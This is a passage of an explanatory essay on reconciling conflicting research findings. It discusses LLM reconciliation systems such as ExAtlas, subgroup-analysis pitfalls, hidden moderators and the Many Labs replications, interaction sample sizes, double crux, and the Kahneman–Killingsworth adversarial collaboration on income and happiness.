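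This gap is serious in a factual dispute. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers the risk of stroke and another finds that it raises the risk. An assistant could write that everyone in the second trial carried a gene variant that reverses the drug's effect. This explanation would pass both tests even if no such variant existed and the second trial's result was wrong because of a data-entry error.

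Chan and colleagues acknowledge testing only the first stage of abduction, and expect users to look up evidence to validate the explanations. The lack of validation matters more when developers use the tests as a reward for reinforcement learning, as the researchers did with a small model, because the reward doesn't favor true explanations over invented ones.

### Predicting one experiment from others

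Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExAtlas*, start from measured results. Their system combines earlier experiments to predict what a target experiment should have found. If the actual result points the other way, it asks a language model why. They applied it to 360 experiments from management and psychology journals and 1,580 findings about education. ExAtlas records experiment i as

eᵢ = (Tᵢ, Oᵢ, Zᵢ, τᵢ),

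where T describes the treatment, O the outcome and Z the context, such as the population and setting. τ is the size of the effect in standardised units, and is positive if the treatment group scored higher.

A language model first expands the descriptions of the treatment and outcome, so that "creativity" might become "employee creativity in the organization". ExAtlas then joins the embeddings of the two descriptions and their entry-by-entry product into one list of numbers, the experiment's position x. Experiments with similar treatments and outcomes end up close together.

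For a target experiment t, ExAtlas considers up to 30 nearby experiments. It gives each a weight α, with no negative weights and a total of 1, chosen so that the weighted average of their positions comes as close as possible to the target's position. If the remaining distance is small enough, it applies the same weights to the effects:

τ̂ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼτⱼ.

If τ̂ₜ and the target's actual effect have the same sign, ExAtlas links the target to the earlier experiments. If the signs differ, it prompts OpenAI's o3 model to explain the findings, for example with a moderator. When no weighted average comes close enough, ExAtlas makes no prediction, and another model suggests new experiments to fill the gap.

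In the earlier irrigation example, an extra unit adds 2 to the yield where 10 millimetres of rain fall each week and subtracts 2 where 50 fall. Suppose an experiment's position is just its rainfall, and the target is a valley that gets 20 millimetres a week. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, because 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20. The predicted effect is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1, which is correct in that model.

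Now suppose the descriptions leave out rainfall, so all the irrigation studies have the same position. If the archive has two studies from valleys with 10 millimetres of rain and one from a valley with 50, ExAtlas would weight them equally and predict an effect of about 0.67. A new study in another wet valley would find −2, the opposite sign. Then o3 would have to guess that rainfall is the condition.

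A wrong prediction doesn't always point to a hidden condition, though. Bao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error is at most

L‖d‖ + (H/2) Σⱼ αⱼ‖mⱼ − m̄‖² + |uₜ − Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ|.

Here mⱼ is experiment j's position in an ideal space that captures its treatment, outcome and context, m̄ is the weighted average of the earlier experiments' positions, and d is the gap between m̄ and the target. L limits how steeply effects change across the space, H limits how sharply they curve, and uⱼ is the part of an effect that comes from features missing from the space. The error can be large because the target is unlike the earlier experiments, because effects don't change in a straight line between them, or because they differ in one of the missing features. The embeddings only approximate the ideal space, and a result can also have the wrong sign by chance. Nobody knows L or H, so a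 user can't tell from the formula which of these happened.

ExAtlas made predictions for 59 of 288 targets in management and psychology and 531 of 1,580 in education, and got the direction right for 568 of the 590. The education result is less impressive than it looks because that archive contains only statistically significant findings, most of them positive. A simple average of the nine nearest experiments also got 96 per cent right. In management and psychology, ExAtlas got all 59 right, compared with 86 per cent for the simple average and 71 per cent for a language model that saw only a description of the experiment.

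### The hiring experiment

Bao and colleagues illustrate the search for a moderator with an experiment from *Discrimination in Selection Decisions* (Lee, Pitesa and colleagues, 2015). In the experiment, 121 men imagined working in a company department and rated how likely they were to recommend hiring two candidates with similar profiles, aged 25 and 50. Some read that the department designed products, which people associate with creativity, and others read that it handled corporate strategy, which people associate more with stability. The researchers also described the department's culture as either cooperative or competitive.

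The table shows the average rating for the 50-year-old minus the average for the 25-year-old, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Cooperative culture | Competitive culture |
|---|---|---|
| Product design (creativity) | 4.00 − 6.30 = −2.30 | 5.89 − 3.27 = +2.62 |
| Corporate strategy (stability) | 6.12 − 4.21 = +1.91 | 3.50 − 5.97 = −2.47 |

ExAtlas took the competitive product design department as its target and the other three cells as earlier findings. With equal weights, the average of those three is (−2.30 + 1.91 − 2.47)/3, or about −0.95, which would mean participants preferred the younger candidate. They preferred the older one by 2.62 points. ExAtlas uses standardised effects and chooses its own weights, but with these figures the prediction would stay negative unless the cooperative corporate strategy department had more than about 55 per cent of the weight. That department differs from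 the target in both task and culture. The other two cells each differ from the target in only one way, and both have the opposite sign to it, so averaging the most similar cases gives the wrong answer.

Lee and colleagues had predicted this pattern. Participants saw the younger candidate as more creative and the older one as more stable. When they expected to cooperate with the new colleague, they preferred the candidate whose stereotype suited the job better. When they expected to compete, they preferred the candidate who seemed to be the weaker rival.

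o3 gave much the same explanation under the name "Stereotype Fit-Context Alignment", and added a condition of its own. It proposed that a competitive department favours older candidates if people compete on accountability for results, and younger ones if they compete on speed. The original theory implies the opposite about speed: if participants think older people are slower, the older candidate is the weaker rival and should be preferred. A single experiment could decide between the two predictions.

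The rest of the example is weak evidence that ExAtlas can resolve disputes. All four cells come from one experiment, which deliberately varied the task and the culture and reported the effect of both. Anyone who read the paper would find no conflict. The cells appeared to conflict because they share a treatment and outcome, and their positions in ExAtlas leave out most of the context. The example also comes from a development version. The final version excludes other findings from the target's paper, so it wouldn't have used three of these cells.

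Bao and colleagues also warn that o3 has very likely seen the 2015 paper in training. Even a model that hadn't seen it could have worked out the theory from the four cells, which describe nearly the whole design. They therefore treat the example as a test of whether ExAtlas can recover a known result, and don't claim that it discovered the explanation. The condition about speed is the only one that isn't in the 2015 paper, though o3 could have drawn it from other work on age stereotypes.

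### Agreement with experts

Four doctoral students in social science evaluated o3's reconciliations of 25 conflicts. Each first wrote down how they would reconcile the findings, then read o3's proposal and judged whether it used the same family of moderator or mechanism as their own. On average, it did so for 61.5 per cent of the 13 conflicts from management and psychology and 80.6 per cent of the 12 from education. The students' judgements matched 88 per cent of the time.

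"The same broad direction" is a loose standard, and the students compared o3's proposals with their own after reading both. Agreement also isn't evidence that an explanation is true, because a student and a model can both propose a familiar textbook moderator. The evaluation included no other system for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the search through earlier experiments contributed.

At the original distance limit, ExAtlas found no conflicts in management and psychology, so Bao and colleagues loosened the limit by half to get some. A few of these conflicts may just be poor predictions. Bao and colleagues also audited all 13 conflicts and found that each drew on at least one other finding from the target's own paper, which supplied between 73 and 99 per cent of the weight. None was a dispute between independent teams, and in each case o3 was largely explaining a difference that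 the original experimenters had designed and tested.

If the experimenters had varied the moderator themselves, the evaluation could have been stricter, because o3's proposals could have been compared with the moderator in the paper instead of with a student's guess. For real disputes, Bao and colleagues recommend using conflicts between different papers, ideally papers published after the model's training ended.

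The students also questioned whether some of the conflicts needed explaining. In one, gender affected how competent people felt after a co-worker helped them, but the effect reversed when the help wasn't empowering. o3 proposed a theory of threats and benefits to explain both results. One student replied that this was the same mechanism with "opposite types of interaction" and added "nothing new". Four other cases were similar. A different result is unsurprising when the kind of help changes, and an assistant that presents the difference as a puzzle makes the literature look more divided than it is.

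### Sentences or measured effects

The reconciliation task gives a model two sentences and no evidence about the world, so the model has to invent the missing facts. ExAtlas supplies measured effects, and a user can trace each prediction to the experiments behind it. Its proposals can also lead to new experiments, as the condition about speed did. But ExAtlas doesn't check whether a proposed moderator accounts for the findings, which the entailment test is meant to do. One student suggested industry as the moderator for the hiring results. That roughly matches the difference between the two departments, but doesn't explain why the preference reverses within a department when the culture changes. A judge that saw the three earlier findings and this explanation should not conclude that the competitive product design department would prefer the older candidate.

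Adding that test to ExAtlas would remove explanations that don't fit the results but leave false ones that do. Bao and colleagues call the part of their system that writes reconciliations "a generator, not a verifier". Finding out whether a moderator is real takes other evidence, such as an experiment that varies it.

The instructions in both systems also encourage a model to reconcile findings. Chan and colleagues tell it to reconcile every pair. ExAtlas first has o3 judge whether the findings really contradict one another, so it can dismiss false alarms. If o3 decides they do, the prompt calls for a single explanation that accommodates all the findings. The prompt lists differences in context, population or measurement as possible causes, but not an error in one of the results, and it ends with an instruction to be creative.

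An assistant may also have trouble abandoning a condition it has already proposed. In one task, Salimi and colleagues gave models evidence about a cyberattacker in stages and asked them after each stage to name the culprit. The models rarely changed their first answer, even though they could see all the evidence given so far.

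## Checking that the proposed condition is real

Any two studies differ in many ways, so people can always blame opposite results on one of those differences. Two trials of the same drug might differ in country, year, dose, the patients' ages and the company that paid for the trial. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, which reports an early multi-laboratory project in psychology, notes that a very large number of variables may influence an experiment, while researchers test only a few.

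Chance can also make a false condition look well supported. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than one time in 20. BioDivergence, the biomedical benchmark, lists 12 specific conditions that might explain a disagreement. If none of them mattered and an assistant ran an independent test of each, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent.

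### Aspirin and star signs

The investigators in ISIS-2, a heart attack trial published in 1988, showed how easily this happens. They randomly assigned about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks to receive a month of aspirin or none, and aspirin clearly saved lives. They then divided the patients by astrological sign, looked for the signs under which aspirin seemed least promising, and put those together. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, gives the deaths within a month:

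| Birth sign | Aspirin | No aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 of 8,587 (9.4%) | 1,016 of 8,600 (11.8%) |

Aspirin seemed useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, while it seemed to halve the death rate among Capricorns.

A significance test might not have exposed the mistake. If patients with each sign were split about evenly between the two treatments, a rough test of whether aspirin's effect differs between the first two rows gives a p-value of about 0.02. That would be fairly good evidence if someone had named Libra and Gemini before the trial. But there are 66 ways to choose two signs out of 12, and luck alone should make about one of those pairs stand out this much.

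A proposed condition is harder to dismiss when it sounds medical than when it is a star sign. In a 1978 trial of aspirin for people who had recently had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, the subgroup results suggested that women wouldn't benefit, but only 179 of the 585 patients were women. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the US Food and Drug Administration then approved aspirin after such attacks for men only, and didn't include women until 1998.

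### Hidden moderators in psychology

Psychologists have long argued about whether unnoticed conditions, which they call hidden moderators, explain why so many of their findings fail to replicate. In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, published in 2015, researchers repeated 100 studies, and most of the original findings didn't replicate. Many of those findings may have been flukes, or they may have been true in the original setting and the new studies differed in some way that mattered.

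In 2016 Jay Van Bavel and three co-authors rated how much the results of psychology studies were likely to depend on context, such as the time, place or culture. The more context-dependent studies replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.23 (p = 0.024). Inbar replied in *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious* that the pattern came from mixing two fields. Cognitive psychology studies were rated much less context-dependent than social and personality psychology studies, and more of them replicated (53 per cent against 28 per cent). The correlation was only −0.04 within cognitive psychology and −0.08 within social and personality psychology.

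Van Bavel and co-authors had tried to rule this out by testing whether the link between context and replication differed between the fields, and had found no difference. Inbar compares this to defending the finding that bearded people are taller by showing that the link between beards and height is the same for men and women. It is the same because beards are unrelated to height within either sex, so the test doesn't support the claim. Van Bavel and co-authors needed to test whether any link between context and replication remains when the field is held fixed.

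Van Bavel and co-authors replied that context sensitivity helps explain why the two fields replicate at different rates. Inbar had allowed for that possibility, but pointed out that the fields also differ in other ways. For example, cognitive psychologists more often test the same people under every condition. If context sensitivity were the cause, it should also separate successes from failures within a field, and there is little sign that it does. But with at most 57 social and personality studies, the data fit any correlation between about −0.33 and 0.18, which includes the original −0.23, so these 100 studies can't settle the question.

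If hidden moderators caused most failed replications, effects confirmed several times in one paper with varied methods should replicate better elsewhere, because they have already survived some changes of condition. *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success* found evidence against this in social psychology and inconclusive results in cognitive psychology. Replications might also fail because less skilled researchers don't recreate the right conditions. In *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, Protzko and Schooler (2020) compared 100 scientists who had each tried to replicate one of five studies. They found no relationship between success and a scientist's h-index, which measures how often other researchers cite someone's work and is a rough stand-in for skill at running experiments.

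Some proposed hidden moderators are more credible than others. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* accepts that researchers whose findings fail to replicate sometimes blame trivial details, such as testing people in cubicles. But it argues that in a dispute over whether eye movements improve memory, researchers could have derived the moderators from prominent theories before anyone ran the replication.

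### The same study in many laboratories

If an effect exists only in some settings, it should appear in some laboratories and not in others. In *Many labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 findings with 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They ran each study in about half of the samples. Fifteen findings replicated at the usual significance level. The median effect was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

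Eleven of the 28 effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain, but most of these were among the largest. Only one effect that was close to zero overall varied significantly. The order of the tasks, testing online rather than in a laboratory, and the participants' culture explained very little of the variation. So the findings that failed to replicate mostly failed across all the samples. *Kinds of Replication* describes a later analysis of 68 effects from projects of this kind, which found little or no variation between laboratories for most of the effects.

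The result on culture is weaker than it looks. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, point out that 39 per cent of the participants were sampled in the United States, and that the average sample was culturally closer to the United States than Germany is. They simulated projects with a similar design, in which an effect shrinks as a country's culture becomes less like that of the United States:

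dᵢ = d_US × (1 − k × cᵢ/c_max).

Here dᵢ is the effect in country i, cᵢ is that country's cultural distance from the United States, c_max is the largest such distance and k is the strength of culture's influence. With an American effect of 0.35 standard deviations and k = 1, the effect disappears in the most distant country. The test that Klein and colleagues used would have detected this influence only 28 per cent of the time, and with k = 0.5 only 4 per cent.

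These simulations show that the project could easily have missed a strong cultural influence, but not that it did. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the real data with finer measures of culture, the conclusions hardly changed. Also, under their formula, an effect that is zero in the United States is zero everywhere, so it can't represent a finding that fails among Americans but holds elsewhere. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* sensibly argues that the project is evidence against dismissing a failed replication because it took place in a different American city, but that it provides much less evidence about cultures it barely sampled.

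How researchers measure an outcome can also hide variation. If people at one site already answer near the top of a seven-point scale, a treatment can't raise their answers much, and the answers also vary less. *Under my umbrella* (November 2025) re-examines four effects from the first two Many Labs projects and argues that rating scales can obscure differences between sites in this way. The effects were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common the problem is.

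Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested hidden conditions more directly. In 11 of the 100 replications in the Reproducibility Project, the original authors had objected to the design before anyone collected data, and only one of those replications had succeeded. Ebersole and colleagues took ten of these studies, revised the designs to meet the objections, with formal expert review, and ran both the old and revised versions with 13,955 participants at 59 sites. In one study, they replaced online workers with students from elite universities because the original authors thought online workers would find the scenarios less personally relevant.

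The revisions made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.37 in the original studies, 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones. In the two main analyses, the average improvement was 0.002 and 0.014, neither distinguishable from zero. Two of the ten revised versions produced a significant effect, compared with none of the old ones. These were the failures most likely to be explained by a faulty design, so the results are strong evidence against hidden conditions, at least those that experts could name.

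Ebersole and colleagues also had psychology researchers bet on the outcomes. The 31 who traded expected about three in ten findings to replicate whichever design was used, and their prices were almost unrelated to the results. Only two of the 20 attempts succeeded, so there was little variation to predict, but the bets give no reason to trust an expert's sense that a condition matters, let alone a language model's.

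### Why interactions need large samples

A study that can detect a treatment's average effect is often too small to show that the effect depends on a condition. Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N people take part, half get the treatment, and half of each group meet the condition. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome among similar people.

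The average effect is the difference between two averages, each based on N/2 people. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is the treatment's effect among people who meet the condition minus its effect among those who don't. It involves four averages, each based on N/4 people, so its standard error is

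√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so estimating the interaction with the same relative precision as the average effect takes 4² = 16 times as many people.

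A study has an 80 per cent chance of a significant result when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. With σ = 1 and an average effect of 0.2, this takes 784 people. Detecting an interaction of 0.1 with the same probability takes 12,544. A study with 784 people would detect that interaction only about 10 per cent of the time, and when it did, the estimate would on average be more than three times too large.

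The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. Gelman gives the first three cases below, and the last follows from the same formulas.

| Effect without the condition | Effect with it | Average effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | the same |
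| −10 | 30 | 10 | 40 | a quarter |

A condition that reverses an effect is much easier to confirm than one that weakens it. If a condition really explains why two people disagree about whether a treatment helps or harms, a moderately large study that includes cases with and without the condition should show it. If they disagree about whether the benefit is large or modest, the existing studies are probably too small to show whether a condition explains the difference.

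Researchers often find an effect in one setting, then look for a condition that removes it. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, if the first study had 100 people and the condition removes 70 per cent of the effect, a follow-up that tests both settings needs about 800 people to have the same power. The blog also suggests that many published interactions probably came from researchers searching their data after a disappointing main result, for example by splitting participants by their father's age.

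### Four checks

An assistant can check whether anyone named the condition before seeing the results. Trial registrations and study protocols often show this. Peto recommends specifying one subgroup in advance, along with the direction of the difference. Investigators in some heart attack trials did this when they predicted that clot-dissolving drugs would work better the sooner patients received them. A condition that an assistant proposes after reading two conflicting papers can't pass this check on those papers, even if it sounds sensible.

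Such a condition can still gain support by predicting a result that wasn't used to come up with it. The proposal that ExAtlas obtained about departments that compete on speed makes such a prediction, but nobody has tested it. An assistant can sometimes check a condition without a new experiment by forming it from some of the studies and then looking up the rest. This works only if the assistant didn't already learn the remaining results in training.

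The best evidence comes from a study in which the condition changes and little else does. Suppose a drug works in a trial whose patients are mostly young and fails in one whose patients are mostly old. The second trial might also have used a lower dose. If old and young patients benefit equally within each trial, age is not the explanation. Statisticians call the error that can come from comparing whole trials instead of the patients within them aggregation bias. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* cites a review of meta-analyses that used data on individual patients. Most of those that described their methods well enough to judge had failed to correctly separate comparisons between trials from comparisons within them. A systematic review from April 2026, *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses*, still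 calls for authors to keep the two apart and to say which analyses they planned.

It also helps to check whether the condition separates positive from negative results in other studies. Two studies with opposite results aren't enough to test it, because any difference between them would separate them perfectly. With ten independent studies, five positive and five negative, an irrelevant feature that five of them share would separate the results perfectly only 2 times in 252, or 0.8 per cent of the time. An assistant that tried 12 such features would still have about a 9 per cent chance of finding one that fits by luck, so it has to count the conditions it tries.

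Medical researchers have turned similar checks into formal criteria. A widely used set is ICEMAN, the Instrument for assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses, which *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* adopts for a survey of cancer trials. For a randomised trial, it has five core questions:

- Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
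- Does earlier evidence support it?
- Does a test for interaction suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
- Did the researchers test only a few conditions, or allow for the number they tested?
- If the condition is a matter of degree, such as age, did they avoid an arbitrary cut-off?

The answers lead to a credibility rating from very low to high. An older set by Sun and co-authors has ten questions and no final score, according to *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension*, which applies it to one drug. Both sets start from a difference between subgroups and are used to judge how credible it is. But an assistant with two conflicting papers often has to establish first that the studies differed in the proposed condition.

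### A more relatable story

One of the ten studies in *Many Labs 5* shows how the checks work together. In 2008 Nurit Shnabel and Arie Nadler published a study of what makes the victim and the perpetrator of a wrong willing to reconcile. The old replication design used a story about an employee who takes two weeks off for a honeymoon. The revised design used one about an unemployed student who returns from a family visit and learns that a roommate has found someone else to share the rent. The proposed condition is that participants must be able to relate to the story.

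The correlation was 0.02 with the honeymoon story and 0.09 with the roommate story (p = 0.012). The researchers registered both designs before collecting data, so nobody invented the condition to explain these results, and the roommate story showed the larger effect, as the condition implied. They also randomly assigned participants to a story within each site, and more than 1,300 people read each one, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain the result.

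But this was one of ten comparisons. If none of the revisions made any difference, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.012. The stories also differ in topic as well as relatability, since one is about work and the other about housing, so even a real difference wouldn't show which feature caused it. Two other revisions were meant to make the materials more familiar or relevant to participants. One was the switch to students from elite universities, and the other added a video explaining affirmative action before a study on that topic. Neither noticeably increased the effect, but they concerned different findings, so this is only mild evidence against the condition.

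The condition's effect must also be large enough to explain the disagreement. The original study found a correlation of 0.27. Even if the whole difference in results between the two stories is real, it explains only 0.07 of the 0.25 gap between the original result and the replication with the honeymoon story. An assistant could fairly say that a more relatable story may strengthen the effect a little, but it would be wrong to tell someone who trusts the original study and someone who trusts the replications that the choice of story makes them both right.

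### When the data cannot decide

Often the checks won't settle the matter, because the interaction is too small for the available studies to detect or because nobody has varied the condition. *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* handles such a case well. In rural areas, people with the new type of bed net had 0.79 times as many malaria cases as people in the comparison group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.66 to 0.95). In partly rural areas, the figure was 0.83 (0.67 to 1.03). The two figures are almost the same, and the test for a difference between them found no evidence of one, so the fact that only the first interval excludes 1 doesn't show that the nets work only in rural areas. The reviewers rated the credibility of the condition as very low, reported only the overall effect, and noted that uncertainty remained because ICEMAN isn't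 designed to rule out a true difference.

An assistant can follow the same pattern. It should give the overall result first, if the studies are similar enough to combine, and then describe the condition as an unconfirmed possibility. It should also say which check is missing and what study would supply it. For the two farming valleys with opposite irrigation results, it could suggest a trial on wet and dry fields with the same soil. Until someone runs that trial, the assistant doesn't know whether the conflict is apparent or substantive, and should say so. Models already label more than a third of substantive conflicts as apparent, so they have particular reason not to treat an untested condition as resolving the disagreement.

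The overall result can still guide a decision about one person. Peto suggests assuming that a treatment reduces risk by roughly the same proportion in every subgroup, unless there is good evidence otherwise, and then applying that proportion to the person's own risk. In ISIS-2, aspirin cut deaths by about a fifth. That lowers a 20 per cent risk of dying by about 4 percentage points, and a 2 per cent risk by about 0.4. Two doctors who disagree about whether a treatment with serious side effects is worthwhile may be thinking of patients at different levels of risk. An assistant can point this out without any evidence that the treatment works differently in different people.

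## How human disputants find the condition

When published studies can't show whether a condition is real, the people who disagree can sometimes help settle the question, because they know what they meant, may have data that nobody else has seen, and can agree on a test. In double crux, two people talk until they find a question whose answer would change both their minds. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and run a study together.

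### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation that runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux for everyday disagreements. Duncan Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of the centre's handbook, gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and choosing a specific test case.
3. Look for a shared crux. Each person can list what would change their mind and then compare lists with the other.
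4. Imagine the crux turning out each way, and check that your conclusion really would change with it.
5. Repeat, because the crux may itself be too vague to check.

The two people succeed when they accept the same if–then statements, such as "if uniforms prevent bullying, schools should have them, and if they don't, schools shouldn't". They can still reach different conclusions.

Suppose Ana says a fuel tax would barely reduce petrol use, and Ben says it would reduce it a lot. To make this concrete, they imagine a tax that raises the price by 10 per cent. Ana expects people to buy about 2 per cent less petrol, and Ben expects about 7 per cent. When Ben asks why Ana's figure is so low, she says hardly anyone changes their car or moves house within a year. Ben was thinking of the next ten years. In the earlier petrol model, consumption falls by 1.6 per cent in the first year and 7.1 per cent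 after ten, so each estimate is about right for its period.

Ana and Ben needed no new data to find this difference in scope. Each only had to say which years they meant, and that question came up at the second step, before they looked for a crux.

But suppose they both mean ten years. Ana still expects a fall of 2 per cent because she thinks drivers will keep buying the same kinds of car, while Ben expects them to switch to cars that use less fuel. If each would accept the other's figure after learning they were wrong about the cars, they have found a double crux. This one is a disputed fact, so more conversation won't settle it without evidence, such as car sales in places that have raised fuel taxes.

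An assistant should therefore ask what each person means before it looks for evidence. Otherwise it might research car sales for two people who merely had different years in mind, or tell two people who both meant ten years that they don't really disagree. Asking for numbers also helps. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but the probabilities they meant ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

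### How often do people share a crux?

Critics of double crux argue that shared cruxes are rare on questions where reasonable people differ. Someone's view on raising the top rate of income tax may depend on a dozen considerations, and losing the most important one might only make them a little less sure. Even if one person has a crux, the other person's view may depend on something else. One critic prefers the way good philosophers argue, where each person gives their strongest considerations, starting with those most likely to change someone's confidence.

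The same critic proposed a way to test whether a supposed crux is genuine. Suppose a man is 90 per cent sure that a tax rise would be bad (A). He says that his crux is whether it would cause a recession (B), which he thinks is 60 per cent likely. If he would reject A without B, then in his view A can't be true unless B is, so

P(A) ≤ P(B),

and he can't be 90 per cent sure of A. This is a strict reading, because learning that there would be no recession might only leave him undecided about A. But even then,

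P(A) ≤ 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

He must have other reasons for opposing the tax rise, so settling the question about a recession might not change his mind. An assistant could check this by asking for both probabilities.

An instructor who taught the method agreed with much of the criticism, but had found single cruxes more often than one might expect, especially when people with similar goals were deciding what to do. In one conversation about opening the United States' borders, a participant thought it would hardly change the number of immigrants. That number was a crux for both people, and they resolved the question with available statistics and a rough calculation.

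The instructor also noted that many reasons can depend on one assumption. Textbooks, school experiments and a general trust in science may convince you that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared. If you learned you were on the Moon, none of those reasons would matter. "On Earth" is a scope condition, and people seldom list such conditions among their reasons because they take them for granted. The objection that cruxes are rare is therefore weaker for apparent conflicts than for disputes where people weigh many considerations differently.

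Sabien acknowledges that nobody has formally studied the method. In data from the centre's workshops, about half of the participants found a double crux, and those who did tended to report a more valuable conversation. But the participants had chosen to attend, and an easy disagreement could make people more likely both to find a crux and to enjoy the conversation. One reader of the handbook complains that the method encourages people to search their own beliefs when they should be learning about the subject. The reader compares this to people with no medical training trying to judge a surgeon's technique without opening a textbook.

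### Agreeing on a test before the result

*Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps in an adversarial collaboration. The researchers identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve the dispute, gather it together, and publish the results jointly, whichever side the results favour.

In the lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman explains why disputants have to agree on what a result would mean before they see it, and why even that may not be enough. He and his wife, Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment and get her to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, within minutes she would find a plausible way to reconcile it with her theory. He did the same when she tested his.

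Before an experiment, it is hard to think of the extra assumption that would save a theory from an unwelcome result. Once the result is known, people can work backwards from it, an advantage Kahneman calls a gain of 15 IQ points. An assistant that proposes a condition after reading two conflicting papers also knows the results and can work backwards from them.

### Income and happiness

In 2010 Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey from 2008 and 2009, in which people answered yes or no to whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry or sadness during much of the previous day. The $75,000 figure was the midpoint of an income category that ran from $60,000 to $90,000.

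Matthew Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, reported no such plateau. He prompted 33,391 employed American adults on their phones, typically three times a day, and collected about 1.7 million answers to the question "How do you feel right now?" on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

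Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They first agreed that the phone reports were the better measure and that average happiness does keep rising with income (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). They also agreed that the 2010 plateau was robust, so it ought to appear somewhere in the phone data. Both patterns could be real if an unhappy minority stopped benefiting above some income while everyone else's happiness kept rising.

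After adjusting the 2010 figures for inflation, they also expected the plateau to begin at or below $97,000, so they compared incomes below and above $100,000. They used quantile regression, which estimates how a chosen percentile of happiness changes with income, rather than how the average does. For example, the 15th percentile at a given income is the score that 15 per cent of people with that income fall below. The table gives their results as the number of points, on a 100-point scale, by which happiness rises when income doubles.

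| Percentile of happiness | Rise per doubling, below $100,000 | Rise per doubling, above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (least happy) | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 15th | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 20th | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 25th | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 30th | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Above $100,000, the rise in happiness with income was statistically indistinguishable from zero at the 5th and 15th percentiles of happiness, and borderline at the 20th (p = 0.08). The plateau therefore applied to roughly the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The researchers hadn't expected this, and the evidence for it (p = 0.023) is weaker than the evidence that the rise slows at the 15th percentile (p = 0.0002).

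All these differences are small. Median happiness was only about five points higher at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

The 2010 survey missed the continuing rise among happier people because of a ceiling effect. At high incomes, scores on the questions about positive feelings averaged 89 per cent of the maximum, so most people had no room to score higher. If 15 per cent of people felt bad at every income above $100,000, a yes-or-no question about feeling bad would give the same result at all those incomes, even if the other 85 per cent were happier at higher ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare the survey to a memory test that nearly all healthy people pass, which can measure dementia but not differences in normal ability. They argue that the 2010 paper would have been right if it had said that unhappiness stops falling at about $75,000.

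Here the researchers sorted people by happiness, which is the outcome itself. In the irrigation example, by contrast, the condition is rainfall, which a farmer can measure before deciding whether to irrigate. The researchers also compared people with different incomes instead of following the same people as their incomes changed. Their result reconciles two descriptions of a population, but it doesn't show whether a pay rise would help an unhappy person who earns $120,000.

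### What reading the two papers could not show

An assistant that read only the 2010 and 2021 papers could have noticed that one used yes-or-no questions and the other a continuous scale, and it might have suspected a ceiling effect. But it could just as easily have attributed the disagreement to memory, since one survey was about yesterday and the other about the present. The joint analysis shows that memory isn't needed to explain the plateau, because the plateau also appears in real-time reports. Finding it required data on individuals, because a graph of average happiness can't show that the least happy people follow a different pattern.

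Kahneman and Killingsworth also agreed on a test. They took the income threshold from the 2010 study instead of trying many until one fitted, which made their result more convincing, although Killingsworth had already analysed the same data for his own paper.

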